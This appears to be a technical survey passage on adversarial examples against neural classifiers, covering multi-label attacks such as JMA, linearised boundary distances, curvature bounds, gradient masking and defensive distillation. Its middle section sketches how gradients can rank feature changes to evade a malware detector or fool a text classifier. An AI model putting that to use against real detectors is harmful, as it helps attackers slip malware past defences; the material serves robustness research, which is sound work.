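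Suppose an attacker wants all three logits of the example network to be equal. Class 2 has to gain 1 on class 1, and class 3 has to gain 2:

```python
z = logits(x)
M = J[[1, 2]] - J[0]                          # (0, -1), (-3, 4)
g = z[0] - z[[1, 2]]                          # 1, 2
step = M.T @ torch.linalg.solve(M @ M.T, g)   # (-2, -1)
```

The step has length $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, five times the radius of 0.447 within which the Jacobian at $(1, 1)$ is guaranteed to remain valid. It ends at $(-1, 0)$, where the actual logits are 0, 0 and $-3$. All the hidden units output zero there, so the Jacobian is zero and gives an attack no direction to follow. An attacker should therefore take a shorter step and recompute the Jacobian along the way.

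In this network, even that can't succeed, because no input makes all three logits equal. Write $h_1, h_2, h_3$ for the outputs of the hidden units. The first two logits are equal only if $h_2 = h_3$, and the third equals them only if $3h_1 = 5h_2 - 3$ as well. If $h_2$ and $h_3$ are both zero, $h_1$ would have to be $-1$, which a ReLU can't output. If they are equal and positive, $h_1$ is three times as large as $h_2$, and the equation would make $h_2$ negative. The linear approximation still gives a distance of 2.24 to such a point.

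Most goals are inequalities, because the attacker only needs one logit to be at least as high as another. The attacker then looks for the smallest $\delta$ with $M\delta \ge g$. In l2 this is a quadratic programme, which minimises a sum of squares under linear constraints. In l-infinity it is a linear programme, which minimises $s$ subject to $M\delta \ge g$ and $-s \le \delta_i \le s$ for every coordinate. Standard solvers handle both, and the pixel limits can be added as further linear constraints.

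For a linear classifier, the quadratic programme also corrects the single-boundary formula's underestimate of the distance to a chosen target class. In the toy classifier with logits $x_1$, $x_2$ and 0, it gives the step $(-3, -1)$ from $(3, 1)$ to the nearest point of class C.

An attacker can prescribe the order of the top classes in the same way. Putting five of 1,000 classes in first to fifth place takes four inequalities to fix their order and 995 to keep the remaining classes below the fifth. Inequalities that already hold may not affect the answer. In the three-class network, the order 3, 1, 2 has an estimated distance of only 0.4, because class 1 already leads class 2. The order 3, 2, 1 has an estimated distance of 2.24, but the network can't produce it.

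### Attacks on multi-label classifiers

A multi-label classifier decides separately whether each label applies, for example whether a photograph contains a car, a person or a dog. It assigns a label if that label's logit is above zero. With 20 labels there are about a million possible combinations, but an attacker who wants a particular one has to satisfy only 20 inequalities, one for the sign of each logit. The rows of $M$ are the logits' own gradients, with the signs reversed for labels the attacker wants off.

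*JMA* (Tondi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) solves this quadratic programme for both multi-label and ordinary networks. The method finds a non-negative weight for each inequality, and the step is the weighted sum of the rows. If the full step fails, the attack moves a short distance in the same direction and computes a new Jacobian. Once the attack succeeds, six rounds of binary search shorten the last step.

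They tested JMA on 200 photographs from VOC2012, a dataset with 20 labels, using an Inception-v3 network. An attack counted as successful only if all 20 labels matched the target. The table gives the success rate and average time for JMA, for a multi-label version of Carlini-Wagner, and for an earlier attack based on linear programming.

| Labels to change | JMA | Carlini-Wagner | Linear programming |
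|---|---|---|---|
| about 2 | 100% (15 s) | 100% (470 s) | 58% (1,361 s) |
| 5 | 95% (79 s) | 90% (420 s) | 0% |
| 10 | 88% (278 s) | 72% (2,184 s) | 0% |
| 20 | 26% (1,677 s) | 0% | not reported |

The linear-programming attack linearises a single loss instead of constraining each logit, and finds the smallest l-infinity perturbation that brings this loss below a threshold. Its designers had tested it only on changes to one label.

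JMA's success at ten labels came with an average perturbation about eight times as large as Carlini-Wagner's. When JMA used a shorter step and Carlini-Wagner used fewer iterations, they succeeded on 56% and 57.5% of the images, respectively. JMA was then much faster, taking 397 seconds compared with 1,461 for Carlini-Wagner, but its perturbations were slightly larger.

The linear approximation becomes less reliable as the attack tries to change more labels, so the attack needs more Jacobians. With the same step length, successful attacks needed about 2.5 Jacobians on average to change two labels, 240 to change ten and nearly 1,500 to change all 20. Inception-v3 was unusually hard to attack, though. JMA changed ten labels on every image for three other network designs, and on MS-COCO, which has 80 labels, it did so for both networks tested.

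Considering every logit helps less on ordinary classifiers. On traffic signs, JMA succeeded 81% of the time and Carlini-Wagner 82%, but JMA's perturbations were twice as large. JMA was faster, taking 7 seconds while Carlini-Wagner took about half an hour.

### Features that can't change gradually

A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, but many inputs can change only in discrete steps. Digital images, whose colour values are whole numbers, are a mild case. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that the l2 perturbations that changed ImageNet labels had an average size of 0.32. Spread evenly over an image, a perturbation of this size would change each colour value by about 0.16 of a level, so rounding would remove it. Carlini and Wagner therefore round the image and, if the attack then fails, try to restore it by changing one value at a time. They report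 that this search always succeeded.

Malware detectors are a harder case. One may record whether a program calls each of several thousand system functions, as a 0 or a 1, and an attacker can't add 0.3 of a call. The gradient can still rank the possible changes. If feature $i$ jumps from $x_i$ to $x_i'$, the estimated reduction in the logit gap to class $k$ is

$$w_{k,i}\,(x_i' - x_i).$$

The attacker discards any change that would break the program, which often means keeping only additions, then ranks the rest and runs the detector on the top ones. JSMA's loop is already a search of this kind, because it sets pixels straight to their maximum. Papernot and colleagues suggested that changing few features would make it easier to attack malware detectors, but their experiments used only digits. The second version of Combey and colleagues' attack multiplies each derivative by the feature's distance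 from its maximum, which is the size of the jump.

For text, a network first turns each word into a vector, called its embedding. Let $e_u$ be the embedding of the current word, $e_v$ that of a possible replacement, and $w$ the gradient difference with respect to the embedding at that position. The estimated reduction in the gap is $w \cdot (e_v - e_u)$. A 50-word text and a vocabulary of 30,000 words allow about 1.5 million single-word replacements. Testing them all would take 1.5 million forward passes, but one backward pass and a matrix multiplication are enough to rank them by this estimate. The attacker can then discard replacements that change the meaning and test a few dozen of the rest.

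These tests are necessary because a jump can go far beyond the region where the linear approximation is accurate. Suppose each input coordinate of the three-class network can change only by 1. The table compares the strongest rival's predicted lead over class 1 with its actual lead.

| Change from $(1, 1)$ | Rival | Predicted lead | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| raise $x_2$ | class 3 | 2 | 2 |
| lower $x_1$ | class 3 | 1 | 1 |
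| lower $x_2$ | class 2 | 0 | 1 |
| raise $x_1$ | class 2 | $-1$ | $-1$ |

The ranking is right, but lowering $x_2$ appears to produce only a tie when it actually changes the label. An attacker who tested only the changes with a positive predicted lead would miss this one. Changes can also affect one another. Raising $x_1$ doesn't help class 2 on its own, but after $x_2$ falls to 0, it increases class 2's lead from 1 to 2. An attacker should therefore recompute the gradient after each change rather than make the top ten changes at once.

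Carlini and Wagner's few-pixel attack gives some evidence that this kind of ranking is useful. To decide which pixel to freeze, the attack multiplies each pixel's gradient by the amount the pixel has changed. When they ignored the gradient and froze the pixel that had changed least, the attack needed 1.5 times as many pixels. This result may not hold for words, because a replacement word's embedding can be far from the original word's. To check the ranking for a particular classifier, one can run a few hundred random candidates through it and compare the actual and predicted changes in the gap.

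## How close the linear estimate comes to the true distance

The linearised distance is a prediction from the gradients at one input. It can be too small or too large because it is calculated without checking whether the label changes at the end of the step. Papers also report two other lengths as the distance to the boundary. The straight-line length is how far an input has to move along its initial gradient difference before the label changes. The attack length is the size of the perturbation that an attack such as DeepFool returns. Neither can be smaller than the true distance, because both measure a move to an input with a new label.

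The ellipse from the DeepFool section shows how far apart these lengths can be. The table ignores DeepFool's final factor of 1.02.

| Start | Linearised distance | Straight-line length | DeepFool's length | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3, 2)$, outside the ellipse | 1.23 | never arrives | 2.08 | 1.96 |
| $(1, 0)$, inside the ellipse | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.82 |

The straight line from $(3, 2)$ misses the ellipse. The logit gap along this line falls from 21 to 0.89 and then rises again. DeepFool reaches the boundary only because it changes direction.

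### How curvature causes the error

Take one rival class, and write $g$ for its logit gap, $w$ for its gradient difference and $D$ for the true distance to the boundary with it. Suppose the gradient difference changes by at most $b$ per unit of distance. After the input has moved a distance $s$ in any direction, the gap is closing at a rate of at most $\|w\| + bs$. Over a total distance $r$, it therefore closes by at most $\|w\|r + br^2/2$. This has to be at least $g$ for the input to reach the boundary, and solving the quadratic gives

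$$D \ge \frac{\sqrt{\|w\|^2 + 2bg} - \|w\|}{b}.$$

In *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) prove this bound for any $p$-norm, using the dual norm to measure both the gradient difference and its change. If there are several rival classes, one computes the bound for each and keeps the smallest.

They also derive an upper bound. If the input moves in the direction that the initial gradient difference favours, the gap closes at a rate of at least $\|w\| - bs$, so

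$$D \le \frac{\|w\| - \sqrt{\|w\|^2 - 2bg}}{b}.$$

The upper bound exists only if $2bg \le \|w\|^2$. Otherwise the slope could fall to zero before the gap closes, as it does on the line from $(3, 2)$. There $b = 8$, $2bg = 336$ and $\|w\|^2 = 292$, so there is no upper bound. The lower bound is 1.00.

Both bounds tighten as the input approaches the boundary. In the next table, the starting point moves from $(3, 2)$ straight towards the nearest point of the ellipse.

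| True distance | Lower bound | Linearised distance | Straight-line length | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.08 | none |
| 1.50 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1.86 | none |
| 1.96 | 1.00 | 1.23 | never arrives | none |

At a true distance of 0.25, the linearised distance is 11% too small and the straight-line length is less than 1% too large. At 1.5, the errors are 34% and 24%.

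A single number controls how tight the bounds are. Let $d_k = g/\|w\|$ be the linearised distance, and let

$$u = \frac{b\, d_k}{\|w\|}.$$

This is the largest fraction of its own length by which the gradient difference can change over a distance of $d_k$. The bounds become

$$d_k\,\frac{\sqrt{1 + 2u} - 1}{u} \;\le\; D \;\le\; d_k\,\frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2u}}{u}.$$

If $u$ is 0.1, the true distance is within about 6% of the estimate. If $u$ is 0.5, it can be anywhere from 17% below the estimate to twice as large, and above 0.5 it has no upper bound. High curvature therefore causes little error if the boundary is close, but even low curvature can cause a large error if the boundary is far away.

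If the gap is a convex function of the input, the linearised distance is a lower bound on the true distance. A convex function never drops below its tangent plane, so the gap can't reach zero sooner than the linear approximation predicts. Outside the ellipse the gap is convex, so 1.23 is a lower bound, and a tighter one than 1.00. Inside the ellipse the gap is concave, so a straight path reaches the boundary sooner than the linear approximation predicts.

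The linearised distance of 1 to class 2 in the three-class network was too large for the same reason. The straight-line length is 0.67, close to the true distance of 0.63. The gap in a deep network is usually neither convex nor concave, so the linearised distance can be too small for some images and too large for others.

Knowing more than the gradient at one point can improve the estimate. The method in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses bounds on the curvature to turn the search for a lower bound on the distance into a convex problem. According to *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (2022), this lower bound is exact if the solution lies on the decision boundary. The solution for the ellipse lies on the boundary, so the method gives the exact distance, 1.96.

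### A guarantee near the boundary

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, prove a guarantee for the straight-line length, which they call $t$. Choose an angle $a$ between 0 and 45 degrees. For every input close enough to the boundary,

$$D \le t \le 2\cos(a)\, D.$$

The left-hand inequality always holds. The right-hand inequality limits how far the initial gradient can point in the wrong direction and how far the boundary can bend away from the line, either of which could cause a long detour.

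Let $p$ be the boundary point nearest to the input, at distance $D$. Suppose the gradient at the input is within an angle $a$ of the gradient at $p$, and the boundary around $p$ stays within $\tau D$ of its tangent plane at $p$. The line from the input along its gradient must then cross the boundary by the time it has advanced $(1 + \tau)D$ perpendicular to that plane. Since the line is tilted from the perpendicular by at most $a$, it reaches the boundary within a length of $(1 + \tau)D/\cos(a)$.

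Brau and colleagues set $\tau = \cos(2a)$, which keeps the end of the line inside the ball around $p$ where the boundary is known to be nearly flat. Because $1 + \cos(2a) = 2\cos^2(a)$, the length is at most $2\cos(a)D$. The factor $2\cos(a)$ falls from 2 when the permitted angle is 0 to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ when it is 45 degrees, but a larger angle comes with a stricter requirement on how flat the boundary is.

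How close is close enough depends on the ratio of gradient to curvature. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest gradient length near the boundary divided by the largest curvature there. The guarantee holds at least within a radius of

$$\gamma \cdot \min\left\{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(a)\big),\; 2\cos(2a)\right\}.$$

The first term limits the error in direction and the second limits the bend in the boundary. They are equal at an angle of about 43 degrees, where the factor is 1.461 and the radius is $0.135\gamma$, the largest the formula allows even if a larger factor is acceptable. Reducing the factor to 1.42 shrinks the radius to about an eighth of this. The published proof mixes l1 and l2 norms, but using l2 throughout gives the same radius.

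The largest radius the theorem guarantees on the ellipse is about 0.065. In the table above, the straight-line length is still within a factor of 1.24 of the true distance when that distance is 1.5, more than 20 times the guaranteed radius. The theorem's guarantee is therefore very conservative, even for a simple curve.

It also rests on three assumptions:

- The gap is infinitely differentiable.
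- The gap is positive everywhere outside some large ball, so the boundary can't run off to infinity.
- The gradient is never zero on the boundary.

Brau and colleagues argue that the assumptions restrict little in practice, because one can replace the network with a smooth function that behaves almost identically on the data. Such a replacement is possible, but it has to bend very sharply wherever a ReLU switches. Its curvature there is very high, so $\gamma$ and the guaranteed radius can be tiny. They acknowledge that the radius is hard to compute for a real network, and they estimate it from experiments.

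### Testing the straight line on image classifiers

The experiments used four networks, trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. For each rival class, the method computes the gradient difference once and searches along that direction for the point where the rival's logit equals the predicted class's. It keeps the shortest distance found. Before narrowing the search by bisection, it tries a series of ever shorter steps, which makes it less likely to miss the first crossing.

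No exact solver could handle these networks, so the reference distance came from a slow attack similar to Carlini-Wagner, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each penalty weight and 12 bisections to find the best weight. Because the reference is the length of a perturbation found by an attack, it may be larger than the true distance, in which case the real errors are larger than those in the table. The numbers in brackets are ratios to the reference.

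| Dataset | Reference distance | Straight-line length | DeepFool | Estimated radius for a factor of 1.461 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.33 | 1.65 (1.24) | 1.71 (1.29) | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.42 | 0.74 (1.78) | 0.55 (1.32) | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 1.09 (2.22) | 0.72 (1.47) | 0.13 |
| Traffic signs | 2.62 | 3.67 (1.40) | 3.14 (1.20) | 0.58 |

The first three columns of distances are averages over the test images. DeepFool was closer to the reference on every dataset except MNIST. However, the linear estimate was accurate for images near the boundary, as the theorem predicts.

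The last column gives the smallest reference distance among images whose ratio exceeded 1.461, based on a random 60% of the test set. On CIFAR-10 it is about a quarter of the average distance, so a typical image lies well outside the region where the factor held. Testing more images could lower this estimate but not raise it.

Brau and colleagues then tested whether $t/1.461$ is a lower bound on the true distance inside that radius. They ran DeepFool, DDN, PGD and a one-step gradient attack, each limited to perturbations of size $t/1.461$. No attack succeeded on MNIST or the traffic signs. On each of the other two datasets, attacks succeeded on at most one image inside the radius.

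Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, rely on this short-range accuracy to measure the size of a decision boundary. They draw random points and estimate what share lie within a short distance of the boundary. They use the fast gradient sign method because it needs only one gradient per point, and they accept its weakness because the distances are short. After long training, many points far from the boundary had loss gradients so small that the computer returned zero, so they recommend a different attack for those regions.

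### Comparison with an exact solver

An attack gives only an upper bound on the size of the minimal perturbation, but for small ReLU networks an exact solver can show how loose that bound is. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) compared attacks with MIPVerify, which finds the minimal perturbation by mixed-integer programming, a search over the on-off patterns of the ReLUs. They measured l-infinity distances for about 2,250 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using nine networks per dataset (three designs, each trained in three ways).

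They ran seven attacks on each image and kept the smallest perturbation. The table shows how much the seven attacks combined, and three of them individually, overestimated the true distance on average. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in true distances explained by a straight-line fit to the attack's distances.

| Attack | MNIST, overestimate | MNIST, $R^2$ | CIFAR-10, overestimate | CIFAR-10, $R^2$ |
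|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, best step length | 44.4% | 0.761 | 31.8% | 0.847 |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 0.923 | 6.1% | 0.989 |
| PGD | 11.0% | 0.975 | 19.4% | 0.952 |
| All seven attacks | 4.1% | 0.992 | 2.2% | 0.997 |

The researchers searched for the shortest step of the fast gradient sign method that changed the label, which gives a straight-line distance in l-infinity. The direction of that step comes from the cross-entropy loss instead of one gradient difference. Recomputing the gradient along the way, as DeepFool does, removed about half of the error on MNIST and four fifths on CIFAR-10.

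DeepFool was the most accurate single attack on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST. The pool of attacks did better than any single attack because the attacks failed on different images. With faster attack parameters, the pool overestimated the distance by similar amounts, 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10.

The high $R^2$ matters because a consistent error is easy to correct. If an attack always overestimated the distance by 10%, dividing its estimate by 1.1 would give the exact distance. Marro and Lombardi fitted such corrections on some images and tested them on others. Corrections for the middle of the distribution worked well, but those for its edge were less reliable. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, a line meant to lie above 99% of the true distances lay above only 90% of them.

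These results come from very small networks, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, while a ResNet-18 has about 11 million. The normally trained CIFAR-10 networks classified only 48% to 56% of images correctly. Even with networks this small, the whole project took about 45,000 hours of processor time. The solver failed to find the exact answer for about 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images, and Marro and Lombardi excluded these images. On one CIFAR-10 network, it found the exact answer for only 56% of the images. If attacks also do worse on the images where the solver failed, the table understates their errors.

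DeepFool's 6% error on CIFAR-10 doesn't carry over to large networks. On a normally trained WRN-28-10, its median l2 perturbation was nearly three times as large as SuperDeepFool's. The two results use different norms, but a gap of that size suggests that the small networks were much easier to approximate.

### How much the gradient changes on the way

For a ReLU network, the curvature bounds fail because the gradient jumps wherever a hidden unit switches, so no finite $b$ exists. One can measure the change in the gradient directly instead. Suppose that within some radius of the input, the gradient difference changes by at most a fraction $\alpha$ of its initial length. The gap then closes at a rate of at most $(1 + \alpha)\|w\|$ in any direction, and at least $(1 - \alpha)\|w\|$ along the best initial direction. It follows that

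$$\frac{d_k}{1 + \alpha} \le D \le \frac{d_k}{1 - \alpha},$$

provided that the radius is at least as large as the right-hand side. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, for example, the true distance is at most 17% below the linearised distance and at most 25% above it.

Melamed and colleagues studied this ratio to justify ranking target classes only once, at the original image. They call a network almost linear at the "mesoscopic" scale if $\alpha$ tends to zero as the number of input coordinates grows. This scale is the typical distance to an adversarial example, which is larger than the region in which no ReLU switches but small compared with the distances between ordinary images.

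The theorem covers a network with one hidden layer and one output. The training data must lie in a linear subspace with fewer dimensions than the input space. The second layer's weights are random and fixed, so training changes only the first layer. The activation function must be smooth, with a slope that is at least $\beta > 0$ everywhere and changes at a rate of at most $L$. A smoothed leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a fraction, meets these conditions.

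The main idea is that training adds multiples of the data points to the first-layer weights. The data have no component perpendicular to their subspace, so the weights keep their random initial values in the perpendicular directions. A perturbation in such a direction is spread thinly over many random weights and barely changes the input to any hidden unit. For a perpendicular perturbation of length at most $R$, the perpendicular part of the gradient changes by at most

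$$20LR\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(m/\delta)}{d - \ell}} + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right)$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $d$ is the number of input coordinates, $\ell$ is the dimension of the subspace and $m$ is the number of hidden units. Melamed and colleagues also prove that the perpendicular part of the gradient has a length of at least roughly $\beta$. If $d - \ell$ and $m$ grow in proportion to $d$ and $R$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{d}$, the relative change tends to zero.

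The theorem gives only a weak bound for inputs of ordinary size. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates, 1,000 hidden units, a small $\ell$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $L = \beta = 1$, the bound allows a perturbation of length 1 to change the gradient by about 1.4 times the gradient's own length, which rules out almost nothing. For a perturbation of length 0.1, it allows a change of 14%. A leaky ReLU usually has a much smaller $\beta$, which makes the bound even weaker. The theorem explains why high-dimensional networks might be nearly linear in some directions, but it doesn't cover deep networks.

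They measured $\alpha$ on two adversarially trained classifiers, a WRN-28-10 for CIFAR-100 and Swin-L, a vision transformer, for ImageNet. From each test image they took 100 equal steps within the same l-infinity budgets as in their attack tests. In random directions, $\alpha$ stayed very small and varied little between images. In the direction of the gradient, each step changed the gradient only slightly, but the changes accumulated, and $\alpha$ became larger and varied much more.

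The second result matters more because an attack moves along the gradient. A test that uses only random directions would make the network look more linear than it is in the direction an attacker follows.

Melamed and colleagues found nearly the same average $\alpha$ for both networks, although an ImageNet input has 49 times as many coordinates, and they take this as support for almost-linearity. This support is fairly weak because their definition requires $\alpha$ to fall as the dimension grows. The ImageNet budget was also half as large per pixel, and the two networks differ in design and training data.

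Melamed and colleagues also compared the logits along a few adversarial paths with the linear prediction from the original image, and the two were usually close. The logits looked less linear for an image on which AutoAttack had failed, and they suspect that such images cause much of the variation in $\alpha$. If so, the linearised distance is least reliable for the images that are hardest to attack. This matters less for ranking classes than for measuring distances, because errors that affect every class equally leave the ranking unchanged.

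### Standard and robust networks

Adversarial training makes networks more linear. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) found that it greatly reduces the curvature of the loss as a function of the input. Penalizing this curvature directly during training made networks about as robust as adversarial training did. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that adversarially trained networks also have flatter decision boundaries.

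Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10. Their normalised curvature is the norm of the matrix of second derivatives divided by the length of the gradient, which corresponds to $b/\|w\|$ in the bounds above. The last column gives the median l2 perturbation that SuperDeepFool found. It assumes that the standard network is the WRN-28-10 used in their other experiments.

| Training | Gradient length | Second-derivative norm | Normalised curvature | Median perturbation |
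|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.54 | 600 | 73.99 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial, with DDN | 0.91 | 2.86 | 4.32 | 0.73 |
| Adversarial, with SuperDeepFool | 0.38 | 0.73 | 1.66 | 1.01 |

Normalised curvature fell by a factor of about 45 between the first row and the last, but the boundary also moved about 11 times further away, so the gradient has a longer distance over which to change. Multiplying the last two columns gives a rough value for $u$: 6.7 for the standard network, 3.2 for the one trained with DDN and 1.7 for the one trained with SuperDeepFool. By this measure the linear estimate improves about fourfold, but all three values are far above 0.5, where the upper bound disappears. The lower bound rises from 42% of the linearised distance on the standard network to 65% on the most robust one.

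These products are pessimistic because the norm of the second-derivative matrix describes the most curved direction, and the path to the boundary may be flatter. They are also uncertain because the paper doesn't specify which function was differentiated. The logits of a ReLU network have zero second derivatives except where a unit switches, so the measured curvature must come from something else, such as the softmax in the loss.

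DeepFool's errors are separate evidence that the linear approximation works better on robust networks. On a normally trained ResNet-50 for ImageNet, DeepFool's median perturbation was 3.4 times as large as SuperDeepFool's. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it was 1.7 times as large (1.36 versus 0.80). In another comparison in the paper, the ratio was 2.1 for a standard CIFAR-10 network and between 1.3 and 1.9 for three adversarially trained ones.

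For a standard network, the linearised distance is a poor substitute for a full attack, even though the boundary is very close. It is more reliable for robust networks, the only kind on which Melamed and colleagues tested their ranking.

Vision transformers don't seem very different from convolutional networks in this respect. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also attacked ViT-B-16, a standard vision transformer, after training it on CIFAR-10. DeepFool's median perturbation was 0.29 and SuperDeepFool's was 0.10, a ratio of 2.9, which is the same as for the convolutional WRN-28-10.

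However, average curvature doesn't always predict the size of the error. In the paper's test on a ResNet-18, adding max-pooling lowered normalised curvature from 22.8 to 14.9, but the ratio of DeepFool's median perturbation to SuperDeepFool's rose from 2.5 to 4.3. Curvature at the original image doesn't measure how the gradient changes further along the path, and DeepFool depends on the gradient at each step.

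## Detecting gradients that mislead, and reporting a distance

Curvature makes the linearised distance too small or too large, but gradient masking can make it infinite. A network's gradients are masked if they are zero, tiny or uninformative even though small adversarial perturbations exist. The gradient difference is in the denominator of the distance formula, so a vanishing gradient makes any input seem far from the decision boundary.

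Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, also counts gradients as masked if they point in the wrong direction or are too noisy, and notes that designers can mask gradients unintentionally. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes measuring it directly, much as validation accuracy measures overfitting.

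### What the logit ratio survives

Multiplying every logit by the same constant leaves the ratio unchanged, even if the constant is large enough to saturate the softmax. But saturation inside the network can make the ratio far too large. Suppose the logit gap is $\tanh(50x)$ and the input is $x = 1$. The boundary is at 0, so the true distance is 1. The slope at the input is about $7 \times 10^{-42}$, which gives a linearised distance of about $10^{41}$. A 32-bit program rounds $\tanh(50)$ to 1 and computes a slope of exactly zero. Rescaling the logits can't repair this because the computed slope stays zero.

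The ratio also fails when the network rounds its input. Suppose the three-class network rounds each coordinate to the nearest tenth before its first layer. The logits at $(1, 1)$ stay the same, but a tiny change to the input no longer affects them, so the Jacobian is zero and the estimated distance is infinite. The true distance falls from 0.4 to 0.35, because inputs just past $(0.75, 1.25)$ round to $(0.7, 1.3)$, which belongs to class 3.

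The usual remedy is to keep the rounding in the forward pass and ignore it in the backward pass. This is the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2018. It works when the transformed input stays close to the original, as it does under rounding or JPEG compression. In PyTorch, `detach` hides the rounding error from the backward pass:

```python
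def rounded_logits(x):
    error = torch.round(10 * x) / 10 - x
    return logits(x + error.detach())

jacrev(rounded_logits)(x)         # (2, 1), (2, 0), (-1, 5) again
```

A defence may also add random noise to the input or to the hidden layers, so that every backward pass gives a different gradient. Averaging the gradient over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation, reduces the noise. The distance also needs a new definition, because an input near the boundary can get different labels on different runs. One choice is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the most common label.

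Finally, training can distort the gradients only very close to each image. An attack that starts from a random point nearby can often escape that region.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is a well-known case in which saturation was mistaken for robustness. It trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, called the temperature, and then removes the division. A first network learns from ordinary labels, and a second network of the same design learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities. With this defense, Papernot and colleagues made the saliency map attack fail on MNIST and cut its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 87.89% to 5.11%.

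The size of the logits explains much of this. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's logits summed to an average of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at a temperature of 100. On the distilled network, most of the probabilities for the wrong classes rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and so did the gradients. Attacks that differentiated the probabilities, including the version of DeepFool they tested, therefore had no gradient to follow.

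In their own attack, the penalty for leaving the label unchanged is

$$\max\Big(\max_{k \ne t} f_k(x') - f_t(x'),\ 0\Big),$$

where $x'$ is the perturbed image and $t$ is the target class. The expression uses only logits and reaches zero when the target catches up with the leading class. This attack succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. The table gives the average l2 perturbation needed to reach a random target class.

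| Dataset | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Carlini and Wagner call the benefit marginal. That seems a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled, but the gain is still tiny compared with the one inferred from the failed attacks.

They also varied the temperature on MNIST. In the original tests, raising it from 1 to 5 to 100 had reduced the attack's success rate from 91% to 24% to 0.5%. With the logit-based attack, the correlation between temperature and average distance was $-0.05$, so higher temperatures had weakened the original attack without moving the boundary farther from the inputs.

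Scale isn't the whole explanation, though. Dividing the logits by the temperature fixed the general-purpose optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues had used, but the fast gradient sign method still failed. Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain this.

Their last test used no gradients from the distilled network. They attacked an ordinary network, requiring the target class's logit to exceed all others by a wide margin, and then tested the resulting images on the distilled one. At a margin of 40, nearly all the images fooled it.

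### Rescaling the logits of a ResNet-110

Croce and Hein found a similar failure in a 2020 defence, a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 trained with a new loss function. Its designers had reported a robust accuracy of 31.4% at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Croce and Hein used PGD on the cross-entropy loss to attack the published model, then repeated the attack with every logit divided by a million.

| Attack | Step size, as a share of the budget | Robust accuracy |
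|---|---|---|
| PGD, original logits | 1/10 or 1/2 | 90.2% |
| PGD, rescaled logits | 1/10 | 12.9% |
| PGD, rescaled logits | 1/2 | 2.5% |
| FAB, original logits | none to set | 0.3% |

Dividing the logits by a constant doesn't change the predicted labels, so it can't change the true robust accuracy. The fall from 90.2% to 12.9% is due entirely to error in the first measurement. The rescaling test takes one line of code and is worth running whenever an attack uses the cross-entropy loss.

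FAB needed no rescaling because it uses logit gaps and gradient differences. Croce and Hein conclude that it resists gradient masking, but it resists only some kinds. In AttackBench, FAB failed almost completely on the network that obscures its gradients.

Another check is to raise the budget until no defence could work. If pixels range from 0 to 1, an l-infinity budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network gives that image a single label, so with ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. If accuracy under an attack stays above 10% at this budget, the attack is failing.

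### From an estimate to a guarantee

An attack gives only an upper bound on the distance. To prove a lower bound, Hein and Andriushchenko replace the gradient difference at the input with the largest one in a surrounding ball. Write $w_k(z)$ for the gradient difference at a point $z$, and $B_p(x, R)$ for the set of points within distance $R$ of the input. The label can't change within a distance of

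$$\min\left\{ \min_{k \ne c} \frac{g_k}{\max_{z \in B_p(x,R)} \|w_k(z)\|_q},\ R \right\}.$$

The reasoning is similar to that for the curvature bounds. Inside the ball, the gap to class $k$ closes no faster than the largest dual norm of the gradient difference, so closing it takes a distance of at least the initial gap divided by that norm. The maximum covers only points inside the ball, so the guarantee can't exceed the ball's radius $R$.

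Any radius gives a valid guarantee, so one can try several and keep the largest guarantee. In the three-class network, a ball of radius 0.4 around $(1, 1)$ contains no switching point, and the guarantee is 0.4, the exact distance. A ball of radius 0.5 includes points where the third hidden unit is on. The gradient difference for class 2 at those points is $(1, -3)$, with length 3.16, so the guarantee falls to $1/3.16 \approx 0.32$. For the start at $(3, 2)$ outside the ellipse, the best radius gives 0.88, less than half the true distance of 1.96.

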